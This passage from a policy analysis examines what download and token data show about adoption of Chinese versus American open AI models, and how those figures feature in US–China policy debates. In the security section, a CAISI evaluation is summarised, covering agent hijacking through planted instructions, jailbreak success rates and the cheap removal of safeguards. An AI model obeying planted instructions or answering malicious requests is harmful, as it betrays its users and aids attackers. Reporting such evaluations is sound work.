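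Their own analysis found that a model that was 10% cheaper had only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. That result compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so it can't show how use would change if one model's price changed. The response to free versions suggests that the effect can be large. Low prices need not mean that Chinese companies sell at a loss. A UBS survey cited by Yicai Global found gross margins of mostly 20 to 40% among Chinese developers.

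### What the tokens were for

Roleplay, in which the model plays a character or helps tell a story, made up about 52% of all open-model tokens in 2025. For Chinese open models, roleplay made up about 33% and programming and technology together made up 39%. Aubakirova and colleagues base these shares on automatic labels for about 0.25% of prompts from May 2025 onwards. Among the two largest Chinese developers, roleplay and casual chat often accounted for more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming accounted for 40 to 60% of Qwen's.

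Roleplay is real use but poor evidence that businesses were adopting Chinese models. By February 2026, programming and automated tasks were driving the growth, according to Dataconomy.

In the 2025 data, more than 80% of all OpenRouter tokens were in English and about 5% were in simplified Chinese, which weakens the objection that Chinese models' gains came mainly from customers in China. But more than half of usage came from outside the United States, so the gains don't establish a shift among Americans.

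### How much of AI use OpenRouter covers

OpenRouter doesn't record use of ChatGPT and other consumer apps, developers' own paid APIs, cloud companies or private servers. These channels are much larger. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, OpenRouter was handling a little over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, while OpenAI's paid API alone averaged about 8.6 trillion. Including that traffic would have made the American share much larger.

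Adding traffic inside China would do the opposite. The head of China's National Data Administration said in March 2026 that the country was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day (Yang, *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*). OpenRouter's total that month was about 3 trillion a day. Its rankings miss most AI use in both countries, so they don't show which country's models process more text worldwide. They reflect a sample of developers who want to switch easily between models and are probably more sensitive to price than most customers.

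OpenRouter's rankings count only its own customers' use, so they leave out an unknown amount of Chinese model use on private servers. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that some companies run the models themselves, while many pay a hosting company so that their data stays in the United States.

### Evidence from company spending

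The payments company Ramp tracks what its business customers spend on AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that in July 6.1% of the businesses buying AI paid for a platform that serves open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic had 43.5% and OpenAI 39.7%. That same month, Chinese models had about 58% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, finds that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on the two American companies.

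Ramp's figures are also incomplete. They cover only its own customers, and they leave out companies that download a model and run it on their own machines, since those companies pay no platform. The 6.1% also includes businesses that use such platforms for American models. Even so, Chinese models had most of the tokens in a channel that few American businesses paid for, and that contrast is too large for these gaps alone to explain.

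DeepSeek's reported revenue is consistent with this. Its models have led OpenRouter's rankings for much of the autumn, but Nolan cites a report that the company made only $70.7 million in revenue in the first seven months of 2026. That is about ten times its revenue for all of 2025, but still only around $10 million a month.

Individual companies show that the shift is real in some kinds of work. Thomson Reuters built a model on Qwen to review documents, a task it had previously done with Claude, and the legal technology company Harvey trained a new model on top of Kimi K3. The start-up Lindy moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, which eWeek reports cut its costs of running models by 90%. Airbnb's reliance on Chinese models is less clear. Its chief executive had said the company relied heavily on Qwen, but Cheng quotes Airbnb as saying that its AI runs mainly on American models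 and that its use of Chinese ones is "limited".

The broadest claim about adoption, that 80% of developers worldwide who use open-source tools build with Chinese models, has the weakest support. eWeek attributes it to Andreessen Horowitz research, but the firm's study with OpenRouter contains no such result because it counts tokens, not developers. The number appears to come from a remark about start-ups by Martin Casado, a partner at the firm. Even as eWeek words it, the 80% covers only developers who use open-source tools and doesn't show how many do.

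## How the figures are used in US–China policy debates

In Washington, people cite the download and token counts when they call for funding American open models, restricting Chinese ones or rethinking export controls on chips. Each argument also relies on an assumption about something the counts don't measure. The argument for funding assumes that more money would produce models people want, the one for restrictions assumes that using a model means depending on it, and the one for rethinking export controls assumes that downloads abroad strengthen Chinese industry.

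### Funding American open models

The ATOM Project's August 2025 memo, which Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* reproduces in full, relies on usage data most directly. The project charts cumulative Hugging Face downloads since 2023 and describes a "flip" from American to Chinese leadership as already under way. It adds that at least five Chinese labs were releasing open models that matched or beat the best American one. It concludes that the United States needs several labs training open models with 10,000 or more leading-edge AI chips, to support basic research, win market share and secure the technology that American AI is built on.

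Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, uses the company's 41% figure for Chinese models in a similar way. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports his complaint that American labs build in silos. As an example, the article cites a security breach at Hugging Face that American models carried out and the company investigated with a Chinese model.

In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) says the White House's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, treats open models as critical to American leadership in innovation because they speed up research, widen access and give companies an alternative to closed models. None of these reasons depends on usage data or on which country leads in downloads. The plan, which is a statement of policy and not a law, also proposes national marketplaces for computing power.

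OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models the following month. Luong links them to DeepSeek's success and to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's admission that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models. This concern about competition and reputation doesn't depend on a usage figure either.

Most of the later money has been private. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 in March 2026 and designed it to run on its own chips, so it has a commercial reason to give the model away. In March, Luong reported that Meta was moving towards closed models, partly because Chinese labs had learned from Llama. But in August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models that run on a laptop. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day criticising American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs".

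Government support for American open models is harder to find. Luong counts the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission among the American responses to China, but that programme, created by executive order in November 2025, is meant to use AI for scientific research, not to produce open models. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, but it was not yet law when The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported its progress in September.

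The best reply to the case for funding is that the United States already had plenty of open models, and developers often preferred Chinese ones anyway. Epoch AI's database, which Luong uses, lists 622 American open models by 2025 and 337 Chinese ones. This objection applies to paying for more releases, but not to the ATOM memo, which asks for better-equipped labs.

Large clusters of chips are less certain to change the download counts, since about three quarters of downloads are of small models. They might help indirectly, because labs often train small models on the output of a large one, as DeepSeek did with R1. gpt-oss-120b is popular for its size, which also suggests that a good American model can find users, but a private company paid for it. The argument for public money is stronger if companies can't be relied on to keep publishing open models, and Meta's changes of course are better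 evidence of that than download counts are.

### Security and dependence

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek, as the Action Plan had directed. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

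| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost at similar performance | One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model |
| Agent hijacking, in which planted instructions divert a model from its user's task | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely to obey as American frontier models |
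| Jailbreaking, in which a prompt is written to get around a model's safety training | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of malicious requests, American models 8% |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones |

The evaluation also reports that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. That figure supports treating weaknesses in one company's products as a national problem. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the percentage is probably high in large part because downloads started from a low base.

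The hijacking result also doesn't separate the effect of being Chinese from that of being open. Only one of the four American models, gpt-oss, has public weights, and NIST's summary doesn't list that model's result separately. A comparison of DeepSeek with gpt-oss alone would be more useful to a company choosing between open models.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, accuses NIST of blurring different ways of using a model. People who use DeepSeek's app or paid interface send their prompts to servers in China. People who run the downloaded weights on their own machines send nothing to DeepSeek, and with an outside hosting company, privacy depends on the host. Neither of the main datasets measures how much text goes to China:

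| Way of using a DeepSeek model | Do prompts go to DeepSeek? | Where the use is counted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | Yes | In neither dataset |
| DeepSeek's paid interface | Yes | OpenRouter, if the request passes through it |
| Another company's servers | No | OpenRouter, if the request passes through it |
| The user's own machines | No | Hugging Face, but only the download |

Hartford is right that more downloads don't mean more data sent to China. But running a model locally doesn't remove the weaknesses CAISI found, because hijacking and jailbreaking exploit the model's own behaviour. Luong warns that companies building on Chinese base models also come to depend on technology with "embedded censorship". Because they have the weights, these companies can at least test the model and train it further, which gives them more control than customers of a closed Chinese service would have.

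The cost finding is out of date. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the newer model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI still put it about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own tests suggested about two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that aren't public, so its estimate is probably more reliable.

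By November 2026 the argument in Congress had moved from DeepSeek to Chinese models in general. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, came to use Chinese models. In their joint report, the committees compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American phone carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that models could be harder to remove, because developers can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

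The comparison fails in one respect, because weights a company has already downloaded keep working even if the developer changes its licence or Beijing restricts later releases, two of the risks the committees raise. Heavy use on OpenRouter is also weak evidence of dependence, since developers there can switch models easily. Derivative models are better evidence, because a company that has trained its product on Qwen would have to repeat that work to switch to another base model.

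The committees also warn that attackers can use Chinese models. They report that NIST called the newest model from Zhipu (Z.ai) the most cyber-capable open-weight model released, and that anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They cite breaches at several South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This may be the most serious risk in the report, but usage figures have little bearing on it because an attacker needs only one copy of a model. The risk would remain even if no American company used the model.

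### Limits on use

The United States has no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. In early 2025 several states barred DeepSeek's app from government devices, mainly to stop data from going to China. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, lists procurement bans among the federal government's methods. Zhou finds that as of October the government had not put Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation, which means training a model on another model's output.

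The Entity List names foreign organisations to which American companies can't export certain goods and technology without a licence. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese labs to the list in 2025, and says that listing them would effectively block American access to their technology. Z.ai's case suggests otherwise, since the department listed the company in January 2025, but it released GLM-4.5 that July and its models were still on OpenRouter in 2026.

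In November the administration was considering a milder measure. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to a Reuters story carried by ChinaTechNews, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It wasn't clear whether the discussions would lead to a formal rule. Such a rule would show which companies use Chinese models, information that download and token counts don't provide.

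The House report goes further, making 12 recommendations to lawmakers and agencies, none of which has legal force. They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and setting up an American open-weight programme (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

### Export controls and Chinese strategy

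Luong uses the figures to question American export controls in a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The controls limit China's access to the advanced chips used to train the largest models. Luong argues that two feedback loops help China make up for this. In the first, Chinese labs publish their weights, developers around the world adapt the models, and the labs learn from those developers and from each other. In the second, factories and robot makers use small models and improve them with data from their operations. A small model that inspects products on an assembly line doesn't need the most advanced chips, so the controls may slow the training of large models without slowing the second loop.

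For the first loop, Luong cites the ATOM Project's finding that Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads, and the existence of more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives. Luong also cites a late-2025 Hugging Face ranking in which Chinese models took seven of the top ten places. The most downloaded was a ByteDance video-captioning model built on a Qwen model. Luong also repeats an Andreessen Horowitz partner's 80% estimate, applying it to all American start-ups.

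These figures show that people download and adapt Chinese models, but not that the adaptations improve the next Chinese model. The best evidence that they do comes from the labs. For example, DeepSeek used R1's output to train a Qwen model that DeepSeek said could outperform OpenAI's o1-mini.

Usage data reveal even less about the second loop. Luong notes that China restricts access to Hugging Face, so the site's counts are a poor guide to what Chinese factories run. The paper's example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. Luong doesn't say whether the factory used an open model. Commission staff wrote the paper, and its publication doesn't mean that the commission endorses it.

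Luong also reports several measures that favour the United States. American models received 93% of visits to the websites of leading language models in August 2025. That December, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits, almost 13 times as many as DeepSeek. Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result.

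Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI* argues that the race is also about who uses the models and how, which is a fair objection to judging countries by their best model alone. But website visits also count as use, as does the use of closed models built into American products. The disagreement is partly about which kind of use matters. Open models may have more influence on what other developers build. However, DeepSeek's small revenue suggests that Chinese companies have so far earned little from their lead in tokens.

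It's also unclear whether the popularity of Chinese models means that chip controls have failed. Labs with restricted access to chips have still built near-frontier models, which suggests that the controls didn't stop them. But the controls may be one reason why the labs publish their weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* notes that a chip shortage makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve users while training new models. Publishing the weights lets others supply the computing power, and also attracts investors and talent. Downloads can therefore be high even if the controls are limiting what Chinese companies can sell.

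Meinhardt and colleagues give a more cautious account of Chinese strategy. They find that state support played a substantial role but was not the only reason for the models' success, and they see no guarantee that it will continue. They also count more than a dozen Chinese organisations developing strong open models, which suggests that restricting one or two would do little to reduce the supply. They advise policymakers to study in detail how people deploy the models, which national totals don't show.

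American policy still concentrates on chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before taking public comments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) says its aim is to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The rule may make the next Chinese models harder to train, but it can't affect copies of the current ones.

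Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) agrees that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

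### How China uses the figures

Chinese state media present the same numbers as a national success. Global Times and the broadcaster CGTN have reported OpenRouter's weekly rankings, and China Daily has covered Qwen's download totals. The coverage fits Beijing's message that China shares its technology. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for seizing a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source".

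Cheung and Wang report that 29 countries joined a new China-led AI organisation at that conference, and that the main benefit it offers developing countries is access to models. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries using the models will also come to accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. The House committees call much the same aim a strategy of dependence.

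Individual decisions are better evidence than the rankings of whether the strategy is working. For example, Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the base for a recent model. The national shares from Hugging Face and OpenRouter don't show how many of a Chinese model's users are in Africa or Latin America.

Longpre and colleagues warn against inferring national strength from download shares, and their warning applies to both governments. A download of Qwen counts for China even if an American company builds a product on it and keeps all the revenue.

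Beijing also has doubts about openness. In the same speech, Xi called for laws and monitoring to keep AI secure. In May the Chinese law scholar Chen Bing proposed three levels of control: a filing process for basic open models, security reviews and export controls for frontier models, and little or no release for models that affect national security. Cheung and Wang found growing support for the idea, but it had not entered legislation by August. The Commerce Ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Such limits would probably affect OpenRouter's rankings before Hugging Face's totals, which depend mostly on small models.
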